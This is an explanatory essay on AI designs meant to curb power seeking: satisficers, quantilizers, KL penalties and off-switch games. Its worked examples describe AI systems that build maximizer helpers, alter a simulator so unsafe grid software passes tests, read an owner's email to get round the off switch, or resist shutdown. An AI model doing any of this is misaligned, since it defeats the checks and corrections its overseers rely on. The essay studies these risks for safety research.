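In some situations, though, a satisficer's only acceptable option is to become a maximizer. The commenter BruceyB gave the example of a satisficer on a game show that wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take a prize of 9 or turn it down for a prize of 10. The satisficer knows it would accept the 9, so its expected total is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is too low. If it became a maximizer before the toss, it would hold out for the 10, and its expected total would be (8 + 10)/2, or exactly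 9.

The satisficer could avoid rewriting itself by choosing a whole strategy at the start instead of one move at a time. It would then plan to turn down the 9. But Armstrong points out that in this game it would be acting exactly as a maximizer does. The two differ only when more than one strategy is good enough.

Designers could forbid the agent to rewrite itself, but it might then build a separate maximizer instead. This would clearly relocate the power-seeking to the helper, which would go on gathering metal after the satisficer had its nine paperclips. Armstrong thought a ban would need exceptionally careful programming to cover every variation of this workaround.

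Commenters on the post discussed changing the target instead, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing and the agent has no reason to make more. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a capped utility function, and that it might count its paperclips obsessively, like Bostrom's agent with 32. Another idea is to require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever. But once it expected to succeed, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its expectations.

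*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a later work, starts from agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, instead of at least as high as the target. This requirement rules out plans expected to produce far too much. On its own, it still allows extreme gambles, as Armstrong's satisficer does. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips has an expected value of exactly nine.

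### Random outcomes and random actions

Agents acting at random don't usually gain much power, which is an obvious objection to the counting argument. Turner and Tadepalli agree that they don't, but their satisficer only chooses its goal at random. It picks one of the outcomes that are good enough, and then does whatever is needed to reach it. They compare acting at random to turning a steering wheel at random, which is very different from driving to a random destination. A driver needs fuel and a working car to reach most destinations, but not to go off the road.

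This assumption matters a lot. Suppose the store has a keypad with a four-digit code instead of a key, and a robot that enters a wrong code gets the pear. Then 9,999 plans end with the pear, one with the plum and one with the fig. If the robot picks at random among acceptable plans instead of acceptable outcomes, its average chance of opening the store is almost exactly 0, 1/3 and 2/3 at the three thresholds. These match the results with the pear default, because whenever the pear is acceptable, nearly all the acceptable plans end with it.

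Counting plans could also make things worse. Once inside the store, the robot might have a million ways to eat a fig. There doesn't seem to be a neutral way to count, so whoever decides what counts as a separate option strongly influences what a random satisficer does.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the original argument. In Turner and colleagues' model, being shut down is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, and most goals favour avoiding it because there are many other states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless for ever, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same mathematics implies that most goals favour going there, so we might remove the danger just by telling AI systems about it. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as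 much the same and wouldn't care how many there were. In that case, we can't infer much from the number of states about whether it would avoid being shut down either.

This problem is just as bad for the random satisficer. If you cut the pear into 1,000 slices and count each slice as a separate outcome, a robot with a low enough threshold will leave the key alone 1,000 times out of 1,002.

### Nobody draws goals at random

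The averages in the fruit example give all six orders equal weight. But someone may have put the pear on the table because they had built a robot that likes pears. If 90% of robots rank the pear highest, only 10% of maximizers get the key, however many fruits are in the store.

Thorstad thinks this is a serious problem for the theorems. Suppose you can help an old lady across the street, which you value at 1, or rob her, which you value at −100. Swapping these values would make you a robber, but that doesn't mean you could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to your options, most ways of shuffling your values favour a crime. Adding these options doesn't make you more likely to commit one, because your values came from your upbringing and your ability to learn, not a shuffle.

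Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but reply that this may be hard and that a goal can reward harmful power seeking without its designers noticing. This is a reasonable claim about how people build and train AI systems, but the theorems don't cover it. If designers' mistakes were scattered fairly evenly over the possible goals, most of the resulting goals would favour seeking power, but the number of bad goals that training could have produced doesn't matter much if it reliably produces roughly decent values.

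### When more options don't help

Tarsney does assume random goals, but finds that a position with more options still isn't always more attractive. Suppose an agent can take a bag that has a 1/2 chance of holding a pear, a 1/3 chance of a plum and a 1/6 chance of a fig. Or it can go to another table and choose between two other bags. One has a 1/3 chance of a pear and a 1/2 chance of a plum, and the other has a 1/6 chance of a pear and a 2/3 chance of a plum. Each of these two also has a 1/6 chance of a fig.

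The second table offers more choice, and swapping the words "pear" and "plum" turns the single bag into one of the two bags on that table. The second table therefore gives the agent more power, by one natural definition. But an agent that prefers pears to plums will take the single bag, and one that prefers plums will go to the second table. If we know nothing about the agent's tastes, both choices are equally likely.

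Tarsney also proved that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict which ones a random agent will favour. The earlier example with ten outcomes shows why, since an agent that is easy to please and one that is hard to please want different kinds of power. In a related example from Turner and colleagues' paper, seeking power requires a detour, so moving to the position with more power is best for only about a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

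If one position allows everything a second does, and also lets the agent improve on any result it could get in the second, every maximizer that cares about anything will prefer the first. Having extra money may be roughly like this. Tarsney notes that a maximizer would even take some risk to get into such a position.

A satisficer that can already reach its threshold gains nothing from a slightly better option, so it has no reason to take risks for more power. This is probably the best argument for satisficing. But the random satisficer also has no reason to avoid those risks, as long as the risky plan is still good enough.

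### How far the agent would go

Getting a key gives an agent far less power than taking over the world would. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad adds, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that an agent that likes having options might even want to keep humans around, because a world with other agents in it offers more to do. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve a wide range of goals, even if its purpose is to save the whales.

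Thorstad doubts that agents would go to extremes mainly because they can have several values, as when fairness stops someone from robbing a bank. But having several values may restrain a satisficer less than a maximizer. Suppose a robot values a fig at 3 and loses 1 if it breaks down the store's door to get it. It can also get the fig by asking for the key. A maximizer asks, because 3 is more than 2. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 finds both plans good enough, and if it picks at random, it is as likely to break down the door as to ask. A low threshold makes the agent less demanding about everything it values, including not doing harm.

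Raising the threshold to 3 would protect the door, but it would also make the robot a maximizer. It might be better to set a separate limit on harm, just as Simon's job seeker sets separate minimums for salary and climate. The designers would then have to list the harms in advance.

### Turner's exceptions and later doubts

Turner and Tadepalli list several cases in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying, and they don't claim to have proved that AI systems will seek power over the world. An agent with good goals might seek power for good reasons, as when a mapmaking robot protects itself from being deactivated. An agent might also be retargetable only in its immediate actions, not in the final outcomes it brings about. They consider this kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

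Turner has since become more doubtful about how people use these results. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* treats a trained agent as if it were trying to get as much reward as possible. The post *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this is often a mistake. Training strengthens whatever thinking led to a reward, which needn't make the agent want reward. If an AI system has never been rewarded for thinking about its reward button, it may not want to press it. Turner later said that the 2021 paper makes this mistake badly and the 2022 paper less so. Turner also came to see the focus on perfectly optimal agents as a distraction.

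The idea of retargetability still partly holds despite this criticism. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would still give an agent different goals, much as changing the reward circuits in someone's brain would change their priorities. If so, most settings of the reward might still produce agents that seek power. Researchers could test this by training agents on many different rewards in a simulation and checking which outcomes they reach, which would be better evidence than counting possible goals.

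Turner also gives imitation as an exception. An agent trained to copy people tends to do what those people normally do, and nobody can redirect it to a very different outcome just by changing a utility function. Like the robot with the pear default, it favours some options for reasons other than their utility. If the people it copies rarely try to seize power, it probably won't either. But it may not be able to do anything much better than they can.

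## An agent that samples from a trusted range of actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between copying people and maximizing a score. Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the better actions people might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as a kind of satisficing that could make an AI system less likely to seize resources. Whether it does depends heavily on which people the system copies and how many choices it makes.

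### Drawing from the best tenth

To build a quantilizer, designers choose a base distribution, a range of ordinary actions with a probability for each. Each probability might be how often a human worker would take that action. The agent ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then works down from the top, keeping actions until their base probabilities add up to some fraction q. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent counts just enough of that action's probability to reach q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

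Suppose a charity tells an AI system to raise money, and the base distribution comes from human fundraisers. They hold a bake sale 60% of the time, which raises $200, and write to past donors 30% of the time, which raises $1,000. One time in a million, a fundraiser robs the local bank, which brings in $10 million and does $100 million of harm. The rest of the time, they apply for a grant, which brings in $5,000 on average. The charity forgot to mention harm when it set the goal.

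| q | Bake sale | Letters | Grant | Robbery | Average money raised, minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $830 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 1 in 400,000 | $1,775 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 100,000 | $4,100 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 10,000 | −$4,000 |
| One in a million | 0 | 0 | 0 | Certain | −$90 million |

The agent imitates the fundraisers when q is 1, and is a maximizer that robs the bank when q is one in a million. At values in between, it can raise much more than a typical fundraiser at little risk. But lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a robbery ten times more likely and adds almost nothing to what the agent raises honestly, because it was already applying for the grant nearly every time.

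### The limit on expected cost

A quantilizer either drops an action or divides its base probability by q (or by slightly more, for the action at the cut-off). So it never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The expected cost is each action's probability multiplied by its cost, added up over all the actions. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the total can't either:

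quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × base distribution's expected cost

This requires only that no cost is negative. The designers don't have to know which actions are costly or how costly they are. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is just the probability of disaster. So with q at 0.01, a disaster that started with a one-in-a-million chance has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If it started with a 2% chance, the limit is 200%, which gives no protection.

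Taylor also proved that no agent with the same guarantee can score higher on the goal. The guarantee is that the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however harmful each action turns out to be. An agent that meets it can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, because that action might be the only harmful one. Within this limit, the agent scores highest by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to take the top-ranked action as often as allowed, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that knew which actions were harmful could do better by avoiding them.

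### Hidden benefits and three games

A goal can leave out benefits as well as costs. Suppose a doctor gives two kinds of advice equally often, and one does $1,000 of good that the goal ignores while the other does $1,000 of harm. On average these cancel out. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 might give only the harmful advice. This doubles the expected cost from $500 to $1,000, which the limit allows, but it also removes the benefit that offset the cost.

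In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when this matters. If the hidden harms and benefits could both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the harms have a limit and the benefits don't, either imitation or maximizing has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The quantilizer has the best guarantee when the goal might greatly overestimate how good an action is but can't greatly underestimate it.

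LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey tested quantilizers in three video games. In each game, the reward didn't match what Carey wanted the agent to do. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the agent earned points for being far to the right. An agent trained to maximize those points stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished.

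Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play did better than the maximizers at the real task in all three games. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a robot hop forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car game and in pinball. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave them a guarantee. That guarantee was about average harm, so it didn't rule out doing worse than imitation, and these quantilizers were only approximations learned from a limited number of recordings.

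### Which actions count as ordinary?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But quantilizing only helps if most of the actions in the range are good, and it isn't obvious how to find such a range.

The simplest base distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability, brings back the counting argument from Turner and Tadepalli. The robot can take a pear from the table, or get a key and take a plum or a fig from the store. If the base distribution gives each fruit a probability of 1/3, the robot gets the key 2/3 of the time on average over the six possible rankings, whatever q is. If it instead gives the pear 98% and the other fruits 1% each, and q is 0.5, the robot gets the key at most 4% of the time, even if it likes the pear least.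 The randomness does little to discourage power seeking unless the base distribution already favours the pear.

Human behaviour seems a safer base, but it still includes many harmful actions. If fundraisers mislead donors 10% of the time, and this raises the most money, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will mislead donors every time. People also gain power in ordinary ways, such as hiring staff, saving money and asking for a bigger budget. A quantilizer that copied university presidents, and ranked their actions by how much money they raised, would probably act much like Charles Eliot, who greatly expanded Harvard as its president.

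A base distribution of human actions helps with Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI points out that building a maximizer could be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the people whose actions make up the base distribution hardly ever build maximizers, the quantilizer will rarely build one. The protection is weaker if those people routinely hand their work to other AI systems.

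The designers also need a model of human behaviour that spreads probability over the actions a person might really take. A model that predicts exactly what a fundraiser will do next assigns almost all the probability to one action, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose between. A less accurate model spreads the probability over more actions, but some of them are the model's mistakes rather than things a fundraiser would do.

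### How small should q be?

In the charity example, 0.1 is the best value of q in the table, but we know this only because the example includes a figure for the harm a robbery does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing an imperfect goal becomes harmful. The paper is about AI training in general, but the same problem applies to choosing q. The agent does mediocre work if q is too large, and may choose mostly among harmful actions if q is too small.

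A good value of q exists only if some fairly common actions are both harmless and much better than average. Designers can sometimes arrange this. If they want one paperclip, they can leave the robot some wire and pliers, so that many ordinary plans will succeed. If every action that scores well is harmful, no value of q will help, and the designers need a better goal.

One critic has objected that a quantilizer is really a maximizer limited to short plans. If you draw about 100 plans from the base distribution and number them, the best will probably be near the top 1%, and its number will have at most about seven binary digits. So a maximizer that can output only seven binary digits should do about as well as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. For a q of one in a million, the maximizer would need about 20 digits. The critic concludes that if limiting an AI system's output isn't enough to make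 it safe, using a quantilizer isn't either. A short plan can still be very dangerous, for example if it runs a program that somebody else wrote.

But two agents can score equally well on a goal without being equally dangerous. A maximizer that can choose any short plan will take the best one, even if no human would ever do it. It is much safer if it has to choose from 100 random draws. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being a robbery, the chance that the list contains a robbery is at most one in ten thousand, the same limit as for the quantilizer. How the designers make the list therefore matters more than how short the plans are.

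### Many small steps

An agent rarely makes just one choice. If it draws from the best tenth of its options at each of ten successive steps, each action can become 10 times likelier than in the base distribution, so a sequence of ten can become 10<sup>10</sup> times likelier. A sequence with a one-in-ten-billion chance under the base distribution could then become certain. The limit on expected harm therefore weakens from 10 times that of the base distribution to ten billion times.

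Taylor gives an example of an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute. Both choices are equally likely in the base distribution, so neither is unusual. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The system could spell out the code for a dangerous AI without ever making an unusual trade.

The agent could avoid this by ranking complete ten-step plans and drawing one from the best tenth, which would keep the factor at 10. But it would have to judge much longer plans, and it would gain less because it would select once instead of ten times. If the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step, and each of those depends only on that step's action, the agent can choose each step separately and the total expected harm is still at most 10 times that of the base distribution.

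Unfortunately, gaining power often takes a combination of steps. Buying a few shares in a company is ordinary, but an agent that does it every day may eventually control the company.

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to agents that move through a series of situations, each with its own unknown penalty. Kosoy's agent compares how much of its time it would spend in each situation with how much the base agent would, giving later moments less weight. It then maximizes:

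expected reward − η × the largest ratio between the two

The number η sets how cautious Kosoy's agent is. Suppose the base agent spends a millionth of its time in control of a power station. If the largest ratio is 10, Kosoy's agent spends at most a hundred-thousandth of its time there. This bound looks more like a limit on power than anything in the one-step version, though an agent might need only a moment in control to do serious damage.

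Kosoy also proved that an agent can find the best strategy in time that grows manageably with the number of situations. With the usual way of discounting the future, the strategy can depend on the current situation alone. This only works if the harm also depends on individual situations. To guard against the share-trading program, each situation would have to include the full record of trades so far, and a million trades have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible records.

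### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Developers of language models already use a similar method. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that developers often penalize a model for departing from its pretrained version while training it to earn a reward. The pretrained version, which learned by imitating text, is the base distribution.

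The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, you take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and then average these over the answers the new model gives. A model that does as well as possible under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

base probability × e<sup>λ × reward</sup>

A larger λ gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. Answers with high rewards become more likely, but the model still sometimes gives other answers.

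A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single answer can become, while this penalty depends on an average. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 makes every answer it keeps 10 times likelier, so its divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A model that gives a disastrous one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, makes that answer 10,000 times likelier. It is more dangerous than the quantilizer, but its divergence is lower, at only about 0.08.

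A high enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. With λ at 1, if the one-in-a-million answer earns 20 points and every other answer earns none, the model will give that answer more than 99% of the time. Carey found a worse problem with agents that choose a single action by adding a score for reward to a score for resembling the demonstrations. These agents can choose an action every time even if it was extremely rare in the demonstrations, so there is no limit to the hidden harm.

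The penalty still discourages large changes and works with ordinary training methods, whereas a quantilizer has to find the best fraction of an enormous number of possible answers. But neither method can make a bad starting model trustworthy.

### Two results from 2026

Marklund and colleagues studied agents that judge actions purely by their outcomes, using an imperfect version of what the designer wants. Their example is an AI system that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded when the grid has few outages and the software passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the system loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The danger in this case comes from the system's competence, since a system that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

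Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it is far enough below what an agent could achieve knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Under their assumptions, a fully capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its goal contains a huge amount of information about what the designer wants. The designer needs to describe many safe outcomes, perhaps millions or billions, because any one of them may be impossible to reach. They suggest that each might take terabytes to specify.

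That estimate seems too pessimistic. The relevant quantity is the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which could be far less than a full description if safe outcomes are fairly common. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Real people's preferences are more predictable than that. Someone who hates blackouts, for example, probably won't like floods either.

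Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that limited capability can make an imperfect goal useful. They consider an agent that maximizes its reward minus a penalty for departing from uninformed behaviour, similar to the penalty developers use for language models. However little information the goal is allowed to contain, some goal within that limit, combined with some strength of penalty, makes the agent do better than uninformed behaviour. This requires that some uninformed strategies turn out better than others, which seems a safe assumption. But the theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be or guarantee a large improvement.

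In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how small an error in an agent's values could lead to disaster. In one example, a railway junction has two switches, which together allow four positions. People rate three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three and still rate the crash at 1. If it optimizes hard enough, it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are more than a million positions, and a mistake about just one of them could cause a crash.

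The agent has more room for error when people are easy to please. If people regard many positions as perfect, the agent is certain to bring about the worst position only if it is wrong about that position and all the perfect ones. This doesn't carry over to worlds that vary continuously, because some possible set of values always has a narrow spike at the worst point, however closely the agent's values match people's.

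Cross and colleagues also considered agents that care about everything people do but weigh it differently. A restaurant's AI system might value both the number of meals and how much customers enjoy them, but give so much weight to the number that it serves as many terrible meals as possible. Naming every goal doesn't settle how to trade them off, just as the laws that require directors to consider employees don't specify how much.

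These theorems prove that harmful values can pass certain tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. They also describe what happens as optimization becomes unlimited. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a remedy but prove nothing about them. Taylor's limit does help with the railway. If human operators cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will cause one at most once in 100,000, even if it rates a crash as the best possible outcome.

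### Less catastrophe or less power?

None of these theorems is directly about power. A design that prevents disasters might not prevent an agent from gaining power, or vice versa. Crashing two trains is a disaster that gives the agent no power, while slowly buying a controlling share of a company may give it a lot of power without causing a disaster.

Maier and colleagues expect strong optimization to bring out instrumental convergence. If they are right, limiting optimization should reduce power seeking as well as accidents. But Carey's experiments measured how well agents played games, so they don't test this prediction.

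Taylor's limit can apply to power if we treat power as a harm. Suppose the investors in a base distribution gain an average of $10,000 each. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 that copies them will gain at most $100,000 on average. This rules out taking over the economy, unless some of the investors had a fair chance of doing that. The quantilizer can still gain ten times as much as the investors on average, and it will probably gain more than they do if its goal is to make money.

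Taylor also suggested limiting a quantilizer's impact in one chosen area while letting it have large effects elsewhere. Designers could, for example, limit its acquisition of money, computing power or political influence. The agent might then be able to cure a disease without being able to buy up hospitals. The designers would still have to decide what counts as acquiring influence, and owning the cure would itself bring a great deal of influence.

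## An agent that does not know its own goal

Satisficers and quantilizers have a written goal, which may be the wrong one. Designers could instead build an agent to do what a particular person wants and leave it to find out what that is, so that it starts without knowing its own goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a well-known result that an agent that can never learn more about its goal can ignore its uncertainty and act on the average of the rewards it considers possible. Suppose a robot is cooking for a guest who never comments on the food. It thinks the guest values fish at either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and soup at 6. It serves soup, as it would if it knew that fish was worth 5. If resources help the robot increase this average reward, it has as much reason to seek them as an agent that knows its goal.

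### Paying to keep options open

Things change if the robot expects to learn more about its goal. Suppose the guest wants either fish or lamb, with equal probability, and the robot has to shop before the guest arrives. If it buys one dish, it scores 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, or 0.5 on average. Buying both lowers the score by 0.1 but lets the robot wait to choose which to serve. If the guest then names a dish, the robot scores 0.9. If the guest never does, the robot has to guess and scores 0.4 on average.

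| What the robot knows | Average score with one dish | Average score with both |
|---|---|---|
| The guest wants fish | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing yet, but the guest will say | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, and the guest will never say | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The robot has a reason to buy both dishes only if it doesn't know the goal but might learn it. Buying both is worthwhile whenever the chance that the guest will say which dish they want is above 20%. Being able to serve any dish is more valuable when there are more possible goals. With ten equally likely dishes, a guess scores only 0.1 on average, so the robot would give up as much as 0.9 in score to be able to serve any of them. An agent can therefore acquire more when it doesn't know its goal than when it does.

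Kreps (1979) gave the classic account of this behaviour in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later, as a diner chooses a restaurant and then a dish. The economists Ahn and Sarver illustrate the idea with a diner who may want either salad or steak. A diner who was sure of wanting steak would be just as happy with a menu of steak alone, but one who was unsure would prefer a menu with both to a menu with either one. Kreps proved that people who value flexibility in this way choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

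Uncertain people don't always want more options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve steak. Ahn and Sarver also consider people who overlook some of the tastes they will later have, and may therefore keep too few options open. Nonprofits that save more when their revenue is uncertain differ slightly, since they may know what they want to do but not what they can afford.

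### What one more option is worth

Turner and colleagues put a number on how well placed an agent is to pursue many different goals, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, and R(s) is the reward that a particular goal gives for being in it. V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onward, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards, so a reward two steps away counts only γ² as much as one now.

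The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total reward into a rate per step. A reward of 1 on every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1. Without the fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. The formula also averages over all the goals under consideration, weighting each by its probability.

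Suppose each situation's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other situation has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If it can settle in any of n situations, its POWER is n/(n + 1). The second option adds 1/6, while the hundredth adds only about 1/10,000. An agent in this position has good reason to gain a few options but very little reason to take over the world to get more.

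How much an agent gains from having more options depends on which goals it might have. Suppose only one of a million outcomes will turn out to be valuable, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each outcome the agent becomes able to reach then raises its chance of being able to reach the valuable one by one in a million, no matter how many it can already reach. An agent waiting to learn a goal like this might never have enough options to stop seeking more.

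Turner and colleagues used POWER mainly to study agents that already know their goals. The average over possible goals reflected other people's ignorance of the agent's goal, and Thorstad objected that nobody draws goals at random. That objection applies less to an agent that doesn't know its own goal, because the agent itself has to average over the possibilities. If it will learn its goal at the next step, and nothing it does before then matters for its own sake, it should try to be in the state with the highest POWER.

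The agent's beliefs about its possible goals can also give states with few options more POWER. If it is sure that its goal will be to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. So the designers can influence how much power an agent seeks by choosing its beliefs about what its goal will be.

Keeping options open can also be harmless or even helpful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after a delay. Until then, the system does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives. A factory robot in this position would avoid spilling paint or breaking expensive machines, because many possible orders require a clean floor and working machines.

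But the same reasoning could lead the robot to stockpile paint and machines. Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, discourages both stockpiling and breakage by penalizing the robot for increasing or reducing its ability to do other tasks. Turner found that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in simple simulated worlds, even when the other tasks were random.

### Asking before acting

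The prospect of learning can also make an agent give up control. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose it to a person, who can approve it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but doesn't know how much the person would value the action.

Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down an old tree. The owner is equally likely to like the extra light and value the change at 2, or to miss the tree and value the change at −1. Cutting it down without asking is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, an owner who never makes mistakes will approve only if the change is worth 2, so asking is worth 1 on average.

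Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or switching itself off. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident about which. In an example from Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. On average, booking straight away is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

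Asking is worthwhile only because the person's answer contains information. Lightning could also switch the gardening robot off, but it wouldn't strike more often when the robot had a bad idea, so the robot would have good reason to put up a lightning rod.

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. The robot gains 2 if the change is good and the owner correctly approves it, and loses 1 if the change is bad and the owner approves it by mistake:

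value of asking = ½ × 2(1 − e) − ½ × e = 1 − 1.5e

The value of asking falls below 0.5, the value of acting without asking, once e is more than 1/3. But if the robot knew the change was worth 2, it would stop asking as soon as there was any risk of a wrong answer. So uncertainty makes the robot more willing to accept correction from people who make mistakes.

Accepting correction isn't always good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's goal is fairly clear and a toddler's judgment is very poor.

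Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the balance lies in one version of the game. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The robot is then willing to ask as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where μ is the value it expects, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and β measures how erratic the person is. Doubling σ makes the robot willing to ask about actions with four times the expected value, while doubling β halves the limit.

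*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns from people's stated preferences. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. The paper also finds that when people have to choose between options they can't rank, their choices look like mistakes to the robot.

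Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. A robot that knows nothing about its owner's tastes will ask about everything, but it can't tell which of its ideas are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more damage when the robot has more actions to choose from.

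### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI system has code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which operating system the computer has, and the AI knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

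| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is as likely to lose 5 points as to gain 3. A person with version 2.0 should approve. The average score is then 1 point. If the AI runs old code without asking, and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI and the person want the same thing, and the person is rational, yet both do better when the AI sometimes acts without asking.

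If the AI said which kind of code it has, the person could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. But telling the person a little more, or the AI a little less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often, and allowing a little communication can do the same.

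This is a serious limitation, because people worry most about being able to switch off AI systems that know much more than they do. If an AI understands a chemical plant far better than its supervisor and can't explain what it knows, its uncertainty about the supervisor's wishes may not be enough to make it wait for permission.

### Finding out without permission

So far, the gardening robot could learn about the tree only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot can find out for certain by reading the owner's email, which lowers the payoff by 0.1.

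| Chance that the owner answers wrongly | Act without asking | Ask the owner | Read the email, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The robot now stops asking once the owner's error rate exceeds about 7%, instead of 33%. It still aims to do what the owner wants, but it no longer needs the owner to tell it what that is.

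Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection in general form. An agent that doesn't know its goal may let people switch it off because they know more about the goal. But it might do better by staying on, learning all it can about the goal from watching people, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to defer. The agent averages over any uncertainty that no evidence could settle, like the robot that served soup. An agent that can foresee this may resist shutdown from the start.

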